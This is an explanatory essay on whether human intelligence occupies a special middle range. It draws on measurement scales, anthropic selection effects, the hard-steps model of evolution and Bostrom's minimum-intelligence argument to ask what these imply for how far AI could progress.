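# Is human intelligence a special middle range? Selection effects, range arguments and what they imply for AI

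## What does it mean to say that human intelligence lies in a special middle range?

Writers on artificial intelligence often arrange minds along a line, with a mouse near one end, a chimpanzee some way along and a human further on. The space beyond the human is empty, but a machine might one day occupy it. The common names for stages of AI refer to positions on this line. "Narrow" AI, which handles only a few kinds of task, sits below people, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) sits roughly level with them. Superintelligence, an AI much better than the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks, sits above both. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use the same continuum in *From AGI to ASI*, a report by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, and ask whether AI will level off near the human point or continue well past it.

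Drawing intelligence as a line doesn't make the human point on it special, since that point is where the people who draw the line happen to be. Anyone who expects AI to stall there, or to pass it quickly, needs a further claim about that point. People make at least five such claims, often without distinguishing them.

- The minimum claim is that humans are only just intelligent enough to start a technological civilization. If that is right, the human level is the lowest from which a species can get as far as building computers, and AI has no reason to slow down on reaching it.
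- The typical-observer claim is that most minds, past and future, are at roughly the human level. A future crowded with superintelligent minds would then be unlikely, whether because nobody manages to build them or because they stay few.
- The sweet-spot claim is that evolution stopped near human intelligence because more would cost more than it gained. What follows for AI depends on the cost. A machine has no birth canal to fit through and no food to find, so bodily costs would not hold it back, while a cost that every large mind has to pay would.
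- The one-step claim is that humans owe their lead to a single change, such as language, that cannot be repeated. An AI trained on human language would inherit the benefit of that change and then improve by degrees, with no second jump like the one that separates people from chimpanzees.
- The ceiling claim is that human performance on many tasks is already close to the best possible. AI would then draw level on those tasks and win by a little, though it might still be much faster and cheaper.

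Only some of these claims put humans in the middle of a range. The minimum claim puts them at the bottom of the range of minds that can build a civilization, while the ceiling claim puts them near the top of what any mind can do. Someone could hold both, but only if they thought the intelligence needed to start a civilization was very close to the limit of useful intelligence.

Whether the human level is special is a separate question from how wide the human range is, meaning the distance from weak human performance to the best on some measure. A wide range would keep AI scores within it for years, even if the human level were not special. Eliezer Yudkowsky pictures a narrow range, with the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side, which AI could cross before most people noticed.

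### Stretching the line

Ranking minds by intelligence doesn't determine whether humans are near the middle of the range. Suppose the order is mouse, chimpanzee, human, superintelligence, with the mouse at 0 and the superintelligence at 100. The human could score 2, 50 or 98, with the chimpanzee somewhere between the mouse and the human, without changing the order. More generally, if *f* is a measure of intelligence and *g* is any strictly increasing function, *g*(*f*(*x*)) ranks all minds exactly as *f*(*x*) does, and a suitable *g* can move humans into or out of the middle.

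In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens distinguished between types of measurement scale. An ordinal scale gives only ranks. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, differences are also meaningful. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero, so "three times as much" makes sense. Calling a point the middle of a range means comparing its distances from the two ends, and an ordinal scale does not give distances.

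The encephalization quotient, a rough proxy for animal intelligence, illustrates the problem. It is an animal's brain mass divided by the brain mass expected for a mammal of its body size. Scott Alexander's 2017 Slate Star Codex blog essay *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* uses values of 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans.

| Step | By ratio | By difference |
|---|---|---|
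| Mouse to chimpanzee | 2.5 ÷ 0.5 = 5 | 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 |
| Chimpanzee to human | 7.5 ÷ 2.5 = 3 | 7.5 − 2.5 = 5 |

The gap between mouse and chimpanzee is larger than the gap between chimpanzee and human if we compare ratios, but smaller if we compare differences. Alexander does not know which to prefer, and we can't decide from the numbers. The same ambiguity applies to minds above ours. For humans to be exactly halfway between a mouse and some higher mind, that mind would need a quotient of 14.5 using differences or 112.5 using ratios.

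Knowing how the quantity grows can settle the question. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, the computing available to AI adjusted for more efficient algorithms, rises about tenfold a year. They multiply yearly gains of 1.5 from better hardware, 2.5 from greater spending and 3 from better algorithms, which makes 11.25, and round down. When an input multiplies by the same factor every year, equal ratios take equal times. Suppose, for illustration, that engineers could raise an AI's "quotient" tenfold a year. Going from mouse to chimpanzee would take about eight months, and from chimpanzee to human under six. If they could instead add one point a year, the two steps would take two years and five years. The step up to the human level is therefore the quicker of the two under tenfold growth and the slower under steady addition, even though the animals' quotients are the same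 in both cases.

Even then, a forecast needs a rule that connects the input to ability, and Genewein and colleagues leave open which rule holds. Ability might grow in proportion to effective compute, so that it would also grow exponentially. Or each further gain might require multiplying effective compute again, so that a tenfold yearly increase produces only steady progress.

The quotient is also a poor measure of intelligence, though it has long been used as one. The table in BioNumbers' database entry *Brain weight, encephalization quotient and number of cortical neurons in selected mammals* comes, through a 2005 review, from work that includes Harry Jerison's 1973 book on brain evolution. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* points out that the quotient puts capuchin monkeys and gorillas in the wrong order. *Reconsidering the evolution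 of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* discusses a study by Deaner and colleagues which found that plain brain size does better among non-human primates. But brain size would rank elephants and whales above people, because their brains are much larger. So the choice of proxy can change the order of the animals as well as the spacing between them.

IQ does not help much. Animals such as mice cannot take the test, and psychologists set its scale by how scores are distributed among people. A score of 130 therefore shows how rare a performance is among people, but little about how much more thinking went into it. An AI's scores may be distributed quite differently. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) gives the example of an AI whose score rises from 50 to 55, which looks trivial on the human scale but might be a large advance for the AI.

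Measurement is still possible despite this. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, note that the units of length and temperature also began as conventions, and they propose a conventional scale for cognitive tasks. They define a task's level as *L* = −log*B*(*p*), where *p* is the share of the world's population that would succeed at it and the base *B* sets the size of a step. With a base of 10, a task that one person in ten can do is at level 1, and a task that one in a thousand can do is at level 3. Since nobody has tested the whole world, they start from the results of school and reasoning tests and have a language model estimate how everyone else would do. These estimates are a weakness of the method, although the researchers check it on subgroups whose results they know.

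Such a scale gives "human level" a definite meaning, which most benchmark comparisons lack because they often rely on whichever graduate students or online workers were easy to recruit. The scale stops at about level 9.9 in base 10, which is the level of a task that only one person among eight billion can do. Tasks that nobody can do have no level. The scale can therefore show AI moving through the human range and out of it, but not how far beyond it has gone. Measuring that distance requires a unit that extends past the human range. Romero and colleagues mention the hours that a skilled engineer would need for a piece of software work, a unit that applies as long as somebody could finish the job eventually.

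Each claim about the human level needs its own unit of measurement. The ceiling claim is about task success, so we can test it by comparing the best human score with the best possible score. The sweet-spot claim should be measured in surviving offspring, weighed against the burden of having a larger brain. The width of the human range should be measured in engineering effort, compute and calendar time if the aim is to forecast AI. Saying only that humans are "about halfway up" is too vague for evidence to contradict.

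### The objection that there is no line

Some critics reject the idea of ranking intelligence along a line. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, an essay for WIRED, Kevin Kelly (2017) compares it to the old ladder of being, on which every species had a rung. He argues that nobody has the evidence to rank a parrot, an octopus, a horse and a gorilla by intelligence. Squirrels remember for years where they buried thousands of acorns, which no human could match, but they are dim in other ways. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. He also places human minds in a corner of the space of possible minds, not at its center with specialized minds arranged around them.

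Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, state the objection more carefully. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are many possible goals and environments, and no single correct way to weight them. One index might give a system a general intelligence of, say, 3.56, while an equally reasonable index gives a very different result. The term "human-level" has the same problem and others besides. The standard shifts, since people stopped treating chess as a summit of intellect once machines had mastered it. It may also be unprincipled, since apes have general intelligence too and could be the standard instead. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call minds that work like ours "familiar" and expect AI to remain "strange", superhuman at some things while failing at others that people find easy.

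Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, agree that intelligence is not a single quantity and that progress can run into bottlenecks. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that neither point puts a barrier near the human level in particular. Animal intelligence is not a single quantity either, they say, and humans still outdo chimpanzees by an enormous margin. They add that biological brains have limitations that AI does not share.

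Each side is partly right, as a small example shows. If mind A scores 9 and 2 on two tasks and mind B scores 3 and 5, A ranks higher when the first task gets more than a third of the total weight, and B ranks higher when it gets less. Which mind is smarter therefore depends on the choice of weights. But a mind that scored 9 on both tasks would beat B under any weighting. Having many dimensions of intelligence makes a ranking arbitrary when each mind is better at some tasks, but not when one mind is better at all of them. Humans and chimpanzees are nearer to the second case, at least on the tasks that decide who controls whose habitat. Today's AI systems and humans look more like A and B.

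The reply removes a supposed reason for thinking that AI must stop near human level, but it gives no evidence about how much room there is above that level. Kelly offers a comparison that may work against his view. He observes that no single machine can beat an average person at everything the body does, although machines taken together can. That is true, but tractors and cranes still displaced manual labor without being able to climb trees or tie shoelaces.

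Later in the same essay, Kelly asks what evidence we have that the limit of intelligence "is not us", which is a form of the ceiling claim. But if intelligence has many dimensions, as Kelly argues, it has no single maximum. The claim can then only be about particular abilities, each with its own limit, and one would have to check them one at a time. The same goes for the other claims about a special human level. If there is no single scale of intelligence, humans can't be in the middle of it, so the many-dimensions objection is as awkward for people who find the human level special as it is for those who expect machines to surpass it.

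### Observers as a biased sample

Even with better units, we would face another obstacle. All our evidence about how intelligence arises comes from a planet where it did arise, and we who collected it are products of that process.

An observation selection effect is a bias that arises because evidence can be gathered only where there is someone to gather it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2000) gives an example from driving in *Cars in the next lane really do go faster*. Two researchers had reported that Canadian drivers tend to think the next lane is moving faster, and had attributed this to an illusion. Bostrom argues that the drivers are mostly right, because slow cars bunch together and so the slow lane holds more cars. Suppose a road has one slow lane and one fast lane, and 60 of every 100 drivers are in the slow one. Those 60 will see faster traffic when they look across, even though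 only half the lanes are slow.

Anthropic reasoning corrects for such selection effects by taking into account that the reasoner exists and is a certain kind of observer. Its two main rules conflict. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were drawn at random from a set of observers called your reference class. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), your existence favors hypotheses on which more observers exist, in proportion to their number.

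Bostrom's 2002 book *Anthropic Bias* describes a thought experiment simple enough to work out by hand, in the chapter *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*. A machine tosses a fair coin in an otherwise empty world. If it lands tails, the machine makes one room with a black-bearded man inside. If it lands heads, the machine makes the same room and man, plus a second room with a white-bearded man. You wake in one of the rooms, in the dark, knowing all this. The problem is to find the probability of heads, first while you are in the dark and then after the light comes on and you see that your beard is black.

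With SSA you start at 1/2, because the coin is fair and somebody was going to be there either way. A black beard was certain on tails but had only a 1/2 chance on heads, where you might have been the other man. Bayes' theorem gives

P(heads | black) = (1/2 × 1/2) ÷ (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/3.

With SIA, you start with a 2/3 probability of heads, because heads creates two observers and tails creates one. The black beard then counts against heads exactly as before, which lowers the probability to 1/2.

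Bostrom rejects SIA, and a larger version of the case shows why many people are reluctant to accept it. Suppose heads creates a million people. Someone who accepts SIA and wakes in the dark will then favor heads by a million to one, just because he woke up. SSA avoids this, but its answers can depend on who belongs to the reference class. Suppose the second room contains a rock instead of the white-bearded man, and the man in the first room is told which room he is in. Nobody could have found himself to be the rock, so he should think heads and tails equally likely. With another man in the second room, SSA gave heads a probability of 1/3. If the second room contains a gifted chimpanzee, SSA gives 1/3 if chimpanzees are in the reference class and 1/2 if they are not, and *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption* leaves such cases undecided. SIA gives 1/2 in every case,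 because the weight it adds to heads for an extra observer is cancelled when the man learns that he is not that observer.

Like chimpanzees, superintelligent computers may or may not belong in the reference class. If the second room might contain one, the man in the first room must decide whether he could have been that computer before he can use SSA to estimate how likely it is to exist.

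## Does our existence show how hard it is for human-level intelligence to arise?

Selection effects matter for AI partly because they bear on an old argument that intelligence can't be very hard to build. Evolution produced human intelligence blindly, by keeping mutations that helped animals reproduce. Engineers can plan ahead and aim directly at intelligence, so they should be able to produce it too. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued this way in the 1970s. He compared AI with aircraft, since birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people managed it. The philosopher David Chalmers has argued similarly.

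Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that the argument must also assume that evolution did not need extraordinary luck. Under what they call "Non-hard Intelligence", brains can improve smoothly from the first simple nervous systems to the human level, and most planets with life end up with minds like ours. Under "Hard Intelligence", workable designs are so rare that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life ever produces such minds. Either way, everyone who asks how hard it is for such minds to evolve lives on a planet where they did.

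The missing premise matters if engineers plan to copy evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that about 10²⁵ neurons are alive at any time, mostly in insects and other small animals. Simulating that many neurons through a billion years of evolution, in a run lasting one year, would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons are. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10¹⁶. Better methods would reduce the computation needed, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether by five orders of magnitude or 25. The estimate also assumes that simulating one Earth is enough. Under Hard Intelligence, engineers might have to simulate a vast number of Earths before one produced human-level intelligence.

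### Does our existence count as evidence?

The answer depends on which rule of anthropic reasoning we use. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) has us reason as if we were randomly drawn from a reference class, here all evolved intelligent beings. Every one of them comes from a planet where intelligence evolved. We were therefore certain to find that intelligence evolved on our planet, whether such planets are common or rare, so Bayes' theorem leaves the odds of those two hypotheses unchanged.

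SIA gives a very different answer. Non-hard Intelligence produces 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets with observers like us, so SIA raises its odds against Hard Intelligence by that factor. Shulman and Bostrom work out that even if biologists found evidence favoring Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepted SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not that hard to evolve. But SIA doesn't favor the easiest possible evolution, because if intelligence usually appeared early in a planet's life, few observers would find themselves, as we do, in the first civilization on a planet 4.5 billion years old.

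Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, propose a rule that avoids this huge boost. They multiply the chance that a particular person exists by the chance of picking that person from everyone who exists. A larger population raises the first chance and lowers the second, and the two effects cancel, leaving the chance that the universe contains any observers. This is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* if each of *N* suitable planets has a chance *p* of producing observers.

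With a million planets, the chance that intelligence arises at least once is practically 100% whether *p* is 1 or one in a thousand. It is 63% when *p* is one in a million, but only 0.1% when *p* is one in a billion. We therefore can't tell from our existence whether intelligence is common or merely possible, but our existence is evidence against values of *p* much smaller than 1/*N*. On this rule, Hard Intelligence would be a serious possibility only if the universe had something like 10¹⁰⁰⁰ suitable planets.

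If we accept SIA, the evolutionary argument holds up with hardly any evidence from biology. But by the same reasoning, anyone who gives some probability to an infinite universe full of people like us must become certain of it, which is hard to accept. Those who reject SIA for this reason have to look for biological evidence that the selection effect doesn't undermine.

### Clever animals on distant branches

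Under SSA, a trait provides ordinary evidence if we could have existed without it. Shulman and Bostrom use echolocation as an example. Suppose we think it equally likely that 1% or 100% of planets like ours have animals that echolocate. Finding such animals on Earth then makes the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first. No correction is needed, because humans did not need echolocation to evolve.

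Intelligence in other animals can provide the same sort of evidence, but close relatives such as chimpanzees and gorillas add little. As the essay *The Octopus, the Dolphin and Us* explains, an intelligent species will tend to have intelligent relatives however lucky its ancestors were. Octopuses add much more, because the last ancestor we share with them lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved good memories and the ability to use tools.

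The ancestors of crows and ravens split from ours about 300 million years ago, and those of elephants about 100 million years ago. Our last common ancestor with dolphins was a small mammal that lived in the time of the dinosaurs. A crow named Betty, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Parrots are clever too, but as birds they share part of their history with crows, so they are not a wholly separate case.

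Learning, memory and tool use appear on several distant branches of the animal tree, which is good evidence that evolving them from simple nervous systems did not take extraordinary luck. If it had, we would expect to find them only among our own ancestors and their relatives. But this evidence only partly avoids the selection effect, because all these animals share a planet and a distant ancestor with us. Nervous systems evolved before the branches separated, so they could have been a fluke. So could some inconspicuous gene in the wormlike ancestor that later made large brains possible. Something similar happened with eyes, which evolved in many lineages with very different anatomy but all use light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had.

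An octopus's brain may also work in a way that could never evolve into something like ours. Shulman and Bostrom compare this with chess programs, which beat people at chess but can't easily be adapted to other tasks. Only our own lineage has gone from abilities like a crow's to human ones. That may be because this last stretch is hard, or because the first species to complete it takes over the niche and drives its rivals to extinction.

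### Carter's hard steps

We can use dates to examine that last stretch. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noted that humans had appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected life of ten billion years. Nuclear fusion in the Sun is unrelated to mutations on Earth, so there is no obvious reason why evolution should work on the same timescale. If intelligence typically took much less time than the Sun allowed, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. If it typically took much longer, most planets would never produce observers, and the few that did would have to do so before their stars made them uninhabitable. Carter preferred the second explanation.

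On this account, our ancestors passed through one or more hard steps, each with an expected waiting time much longer than the time a planet stays habitable. The economist Robin Hanson compares this to a burglar who has one hour to pick five locks that take, on average, 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Most attempts fail. In the rare successes, the two easy locks still take about as long as usual, but the three hard ones each take about a quarter of an hour, so someone who heard only about the successes could not tell which lock was the hardest.

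Suppose each step has a constant chance *λ* per year of happening once the previous step is complete. The chance that it happens in a particular year, after a wait of *t* years, is about *λe*^(−*λt*). If the habitable window lasts *T* years and the step is hard, *λT* is tiny, so *e*^(−*λt*) stays close to 1 and every year in the window is almost equally likely. For *n* hard steps in a fixed order, any particular set of dates has a probability close to *λ*₁ × *λ*₂ × … × *λ*ₙ.

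Making a step harder reduces this product, so fewer planets succeed. But the product is the same for every set of dates. On the planets that do succeed, the dates are therefore spread like *n* points thrown at random onto a line of length *T*. Those points cut the line into *n* + 1 pieces with equal average lengths, which gives

expected gap between steps = expected time left at the end = *T*/(*n* + 1).

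Researchers introduced the same mathematics in 1953 to explain when cancers appear, as *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) notes. Several unlikely mutations have to occur within one lifetime for a cancer to develop, and the timing of cancers follows the predicted power law.

Earth is about 4.54 billion years old, and the brightening Sun will probably make it uninhabitable in about another billion. With *T* = 5.5 billion years and five hard steps, the average gap between steps is 0.92 billion years, and the last step occurs on average at 4.58 billion years, close to Earth's present age. Carter first proposed only one or two steps because he assumed that Earth would stay habitable for as long as the Sun burned hydrogen. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, Carter (2007) used the shorter window and raised the number to five or six. His candidates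 include the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction, large animals and human beings.

Our timing is evidence against a much longer chain of hard steps. Among successful planets, the chance of finishing by time *t* is (*t*/*T*)^*n*, where *T* is the length of the window and *n* is the number of hard steps. We finished with about four-fifths of the window gone. With seven hard steps, 21% of successful planets would finish at least that early, but with twenty only about 1% would. This matters for AI because the worst case for engineers is that brains improved through hundreds of separate lucky steps. Even allowing for selection effects, that many steps would be extremely unlikely to finish with a billion years left.

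### How long did the last stretch take?

We can also apply the model to the evolution from apes to humans. If becoming human was a hard step that could begin only once ape-level brains existed, the wait for it should have been about as long as the other waits, on the order of a billion years. The chance that a given gap is shorter than *g* is 1 − (1 − *g*/*T*)^*n*, so the result depends on when the wait began.

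Shulman and Bostrom put the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees at six million years ago. A more generous figure of 20 million years allows for older animals with ape-level brains. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, starts much earlier, and sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years. With *n* = 5 and *T* = 5.5 billion years, the three starting points give these results:

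| Start of the last stretch | Length of the gap | Chance of a gap this short |
|---|---|---|
| Common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees | 6 million years | 0.5% |
| Ape-level brains, on the generous figure | 20 million years | 1.8% |
| Earliest date at which Watson thinks a technological species was possible | 500 million years | 38% |

If the wait for the last step to human-level intelligence began with the apes, that step was probably not hard. The chance of a gap of 20 million years or less is about 2% if the step was hard, but 63%, or about 35 times as high, if it typically took 20 million years.

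But we choose apes as the starting point with hindsight, because our ancestors were apes shortly before they were human. A civilization of octopuses would find slightly less clever octopuses in its own recent past, and could conclude just as easily that the last stretch of its evolution had been quick. The test can't detect luck that came before its starting point, and all the luck might have been in producing an animal with the right combination of brain, hands and social life, after which the rest followed easily.

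Shulman and Bostrom therefore conclude only that at most one hard step occurred in the six million years since our lineage split from that of chimpanzees. One is still possible because the final step may have been possible since long before there were apes. But a series of independent flukes in recent human evolution is very unlikely. Watson counts the origin of humans as a hard step, and with a starting point of 500 million years, the dates are consistent with this.

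Some kinds of luck would not show up in the dates. If nervous systems evolved quickly on most planets, but the first kind to appear took over and usually couldn't develop into anything like a human brain, few planets would produce intelligence. Yet the history of a successful planet would look ordinary. The timing model is sensitive to long waits, but here chance would quickly and permanently settle which kind of nervous system a planet has.

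### Estimating the odds from the fossil record

Carter assumed that the steps were hard and worked out how many there were. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues instead fixed the list of transitions and used their dates to infer how hard each one was. The fullest version of their analysis has four transitions: the origin of life 3.8 billion years ago, complex cells 1.8 billion years ago, sexual reproduction 1.2 billion years ago, and human intelligence today. They put the start of Earth's habitability at 4.2 billion years ago and its end a billion years from now.

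Since nobody knows how long such transitions usually take, they used a prior on the expected waiting time that gives equal probability to every power of ten, from minutes (about as fast as bacteria divide) to 10¹⁹ years. They then calculated how likely the observed dates would be for each combination of waiting times, and divided by the chance that all the transitions would fit into Earth's habitable lifetime. This division corrects for the selection effect, because nobody would exist to collect the dates on a planet where the sequence had failed.

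| Chance that a planet like Earth completes all four transitions | Probability before using the dates | Probability after using the dates |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 100 | 18% | 0.03% |
| More than 1 in 10¹² | 39% | 1.4% |
| More than 1 in 10²⁴ | 71% | 11% |

There are roughly 10²⁴ stars in the observable universe, so the last row suggests that we may well be alone in it. But this result depends heavily on the prior. The dates rule out very short waits, since a transition that usually took a thousand years would not have taken a billion, but they can't rule out very long ones, because observers would see similar dates however improbable the transition was. The calculation therefore removes most of the powers of ten below a billion years and keeps nearly all of those above. A prior that allowed longer waits would make intelligence look even rarer.

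Snyder-Beattie and colleagues examine this dependence themselves. In a model with three transitions, they would have to assume that no transition has an expected wait of more than about 40 billion years to get even a 10% probability that intelligent life had a better than one-in-ten chance of arising. They consider that limit unreasonably strict. When they made the later transitions wait for oxygen, they still found a more than 60% probability that the chance was below one in 10¹². But adopting SIA would overturn the result, as would finding that life or complex cells had arisen a second time.

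The analysis can't show where the difficulty lies, which limits what it implies for AI. Its last transition runs from the origin of sex to the present, so it combines the first animals, the first nervous systems and the whole growth of the brain. Intelligent life could be extremely rare because complex cells are rare, but that wouldn't make AI harder to build, since engineers don't need to make cells. Researchers also disagree about how easily life begins, but the answer wouldn't change how hard it is to program a human-level mind. *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (2025) argues that life starts quickly even after allowing for the selection effect, whereas Brewer and colleagues find that life could be very rare despite its early start on Earth.

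### Did the planet set the pace?

Carter rejected the idea that intelligence evolves easily because he could not think why it would then have evolved so late. Mills, Macalady and colleagues propose a reason in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). Judging by the highest settlements, humans can't live permanently with less than about 53 to 59% of today's oxygen. The atmosphere reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago, so for 91% of Earth's history, humans could not have lived here permanently. Open fires need nearly 88% of today's oxygen. Complex cells and animals needed less, but they also could not evolve until there was enough. On this view, each transition came fairly soon after the environment allowed it, and humans evolved late because the environment was not suitable earlier.

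The paper reviews evidence from geology and biology, much of it about why some transitions seem to have happened only once. These transitions may have been improbable. The first success may instead have prevented a second, for example because an established group of organisms already occupied all the available space. Or a transition may have happened several times, but only one of the lineages left descendants.

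A small amoeba called *Paulinella* shows how evidence that an evolutionary step happened more than once could disappear. Biologists long thought that complex cells had only once captured a photosynthetic bacterium and turned it into a working part of themselves, in the ancestor of algae and land plants. *Paulinella* seems to have done it again between 90 and 140 million years ago. Only three such species are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If those three had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have known about the second capture.

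Mills and colleagues raise similar doubts about human uniqueness. Tool use, problem solving and social learning occur in other animals. Neanderthals may have had something close to human intelligence, and our species may have helped to eliminate them. Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. Their argument shows only that the history can be explained without hard steps.

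Hanson (2025), in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, accepts that any one transition might have been delayed until the environment allowed it, but thinks the overall pattern still needs an explanation. The great transitions are spaced roughly evenly, and the time left before Earth becomes uninhabitable is about as long as the gaps between them. The hard-steps model predicts both facts, which otherwise look like coincidences.

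The even spacing is weaker evidence than it seems. For the five most popular candidates, Mills and colleagues find an average gap of 0.84 billion years, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 billion. Five random points on a line of 5.5 billion years would have an average gap of 0.92 billion and a standard deviation of nearly 0.8 billion. The real gaps are more regular than the model predicts. One reason may be that people choose the candidates partly for their spacing, which Watson lists among the criteria.

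Watson tries to combine the two explanations. A hard step may start a change that takes hundreds of millions of years to finish, as when bacteria began to release oxygen long before it built up in the air. The next step can't happen until that change is finished. If there are *n* hard steps in a window of length *T*, and the delays add up to *Δ*, the expected date of the last step becomes (*nT* + *Δ*)/(*n* + 1). Watson takes a window of about 5.7 billion years and puts humans 80% of the way through it. The best fit is then four hard steps without delays, or between two and three with delays totaling 1.5 billion years. Both counts include the origin of humans.

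Astronomers may be able to choose between these accounts. If there are no hard steps, many older Earth-like planets should have oxygen-rich atmospheres. If oxygen-releasing photosynthesis was a hard step, such atmospheres should be extremely rare. Such observations would be good evidence about photosynthesis but weak evidence about brains.

### The silence of the sky

We have also found no sign of other civilizations. Even slow spacecraft could cross the galaxy in about 100 million years, and the galaxy is around 10 billion years old, so an expanding civilization would have had plenty of time to get here. Hanson calls whatever prevents this the Great Filter, meaning the combined improbability of all the steps from dead matter to a civilization that spreads through space. He estimates that such civilizations appear about once per million galaxies, and objects that Mills and colleagues do not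 explain what else could make them so rare.

The lack of any sign of alien civilizations is only limited evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to arise. Had another civilization settled Earth long ago, humans would probably never have evolved, so a selection effect helps explain why Earth was left alone. It does not explain why astronomers see nothing elsewhere, but Mills and colleagues report that most people who search for alien signals aren't surprised, given how little of the sky they have examined. *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026) finds only two plausible explanations: technological civilizations have always been rare in the galaxy, or they are deliberately hiding from us.

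Civilizations may also be short-lived. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026) models planets as passing through four stages and being detectable from elsewhere only in the last, the "Space Age". That stage may itself cause intelligent life to go extinct, so a silent galaxy could have produced many intelligent species. SIA favors explanations of this kind because they allow more observers like us to have existed.

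Even if intelligent species are rare, the obstacle could lie at any step on the way to intelligence. *The Octopus, the Dolphin and Us* uses evidence from separate lineages to argue that the main obstacle is unlikely to lie between the first simple brains and dolphins. The essay tentatively places it before nervous systems evolved. In that case, we would see no signs of other civilizations even though intelligence evolves readily once animals have brains.

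### What still matters for AI

When Shulman and Bostrom wrote, evolution was the only process known to have produced anything like general intelligence. Since then, engineers have built systems that hold conversations, write software and prove new theorems, without repeating the history of life. The selection effect that weakens the evolutionary argument doesn't apply to this evidence, because humans would exist whether or not machine learning had worked. We can therefore take its success at face value, as we can the evolution of echolocation. That success counts heavily against the idea that workable designs for these abilities are too rare for engineers to find.

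These systems learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so they started with much of what biological and cultural evolution had already discovered. Their success therefore doesn't show that a search from nothing would quickly reach the human level, nor does it reduce our uncertainty about how many planets are inhabited. This hardly matters for forecasting AI, because the writing exists and engineers can use it.

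The evolutionary evidence is now most useful for abilities that AI still lacks. If such an ability has appeared in octopuses and crows as well as in people, it probably doesn't depend on a design that evolution found by a fluke, unless their common ancestor already had the essential part. If only humans have it, we can't tell from other species how lucky our ancestors were. The timing of our evolution makes a long series of lucky steps unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a single one.

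None of this shows that intelligence is limited to the human level. Even if evolution needed great luck to produce us, the next improvement might be easy for an engineer who can study the result. And if apes evolved into people quickly, our ancestors had little time to evolve further before they began to build a civilization, which is roughly what we would expect if the minimum claim is true.

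## Are humans about the least intelligent species that could build a civilization?

Bostrom (2014) notes in *Superintelligence* that our ancestors lived in trees a few million years ago. They then evolved upright posture, opposable thumbs and fairly small changes in the brain, after which they could think abstractly and build up knowledge over generations. Bostrom infers that we are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", and that we filled that niche because we got there first, not because we were the species best suited to it.

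The argument has three premises: intelligence rose slowly in our lineage compared with the pace of cultural change, starting a civilization takes some minimum of intelligence, and once a species reaches that minimum, its culture changes much faster than its genes. If all three are true, civilization begins before evolution can add much more intelligence. Bostrom calls the rise of our species swift by evolutionary standards, but it still took millions of years. By contrast, Robin Hanson estimates, in figures Bostrom quotes, that output doubled every 909 years in farming societies and doubles every 6.3 years in industrial ones.

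A post on the blog Technically Exists, *How intelligent are we?*, uses the same contrast to argue that evolution may not have stopped at our level of intelligence. Going from chimpanzee-like brains to human ones took about five million years, but farming began only 12,000 years ago, too recently for us to notice any further rise. The essay *How minimal is our intelligence?* discusses a corollary, which it credits to the writer Gwern, that the founders of a civilization should find its problems hard. A species that found them easy would probably have founded a civilization earlier.

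### How far above the minimum could we be?

We can turn the argument into a simple model. Let *r* be the rate at which evolution raises intelligence, and let *D* be the delay between reaching the minimum and starting a civilization. Then

overshoot above the minimum = *r* × *D*.

Nobody can measure the intelligence of extinct species, so we have to use brain volume as a stand-in. According to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, brain volume grew from about 450 cubic centimeters (cc) in *Australopithecus*, three million years ago, to between 1,350 and 1,500 cc in our own species. The lower figure gives an increase of 900 cc, or an average of 3 cc every 10,000 years. If our ancestors reached the minimum intelligence needed to build a civilization when our species appeared, about 300,000 years ago, then at that rate they would have gained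 about 90 cc since.

A difference of 90 cc is less than the standard deviation of brain volume among living people, which is about 124 cc, as Gingerich (2022) reports in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*. A brain 90 cc below today's average would still be larger than the brains of more than a fifth of living people.

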